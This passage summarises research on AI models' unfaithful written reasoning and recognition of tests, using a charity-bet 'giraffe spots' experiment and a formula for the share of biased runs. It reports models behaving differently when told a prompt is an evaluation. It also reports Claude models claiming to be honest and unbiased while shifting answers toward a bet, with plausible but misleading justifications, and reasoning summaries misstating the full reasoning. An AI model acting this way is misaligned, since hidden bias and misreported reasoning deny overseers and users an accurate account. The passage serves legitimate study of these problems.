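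The giraffe experiment gives some direct evidence that recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. When Betley and colleagues added a note saying that the prompt was an evaluation, the bias fell on average. Without the note, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested in only about 5% of its full written reasoning, so recognition probably didn't explain most of the original result, although that figure counts only the suspicions the model wrote down.

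Written reasoning can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimating the total number of spots on giraffes, and a bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. The model wrote that it would ignore the bet and give an honest answer. It then revised its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48 and 41 million, and stopped at 36 million. It gave a plausible reason for each revision, such as a lower number of spots per giraffe.

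One example can't show that the bet caused the revisions, but the distribution of answers can show how often it must have had an effect. Betley and colleagues estimate the share of biased runs as

$$p_{\text{biased}} = \frac{p_{\text{bet}} - p_{\text{baseline}}}{1-p_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where $p_{\text{bet}}$ is the share of answers on the good side with the bet and $p_{\text{baseline}}$ is the share without it. If these are 90% and 50%, the bet must have affected 80 runs in every 100. If the model admitted or even mentioned a possible bias in only 30 of those 100 runs, at least 50 affected runs gave the reader no warning.

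By this method, Claude models claimed to be accurate and unbiased in a large share of their biased runs, while Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that they were aiming to help the good cause. Most companies show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, which can make a model look more candid than it is. Summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning sometimes stated that the bet had influenced the estimate when the full reasoning did not mention this, and sometimes left out the model's claims to be honest.

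OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model describes written reasoning that reveals less. This also makes test recognition harder to measure, because a model that stops writing that it might be in a test will appear to recognise fewer tests. Researchers can still compare answers to matched prompts when the reasoning reveals nothing, but they have to guess which detail of the prompt might affect the model's answers.
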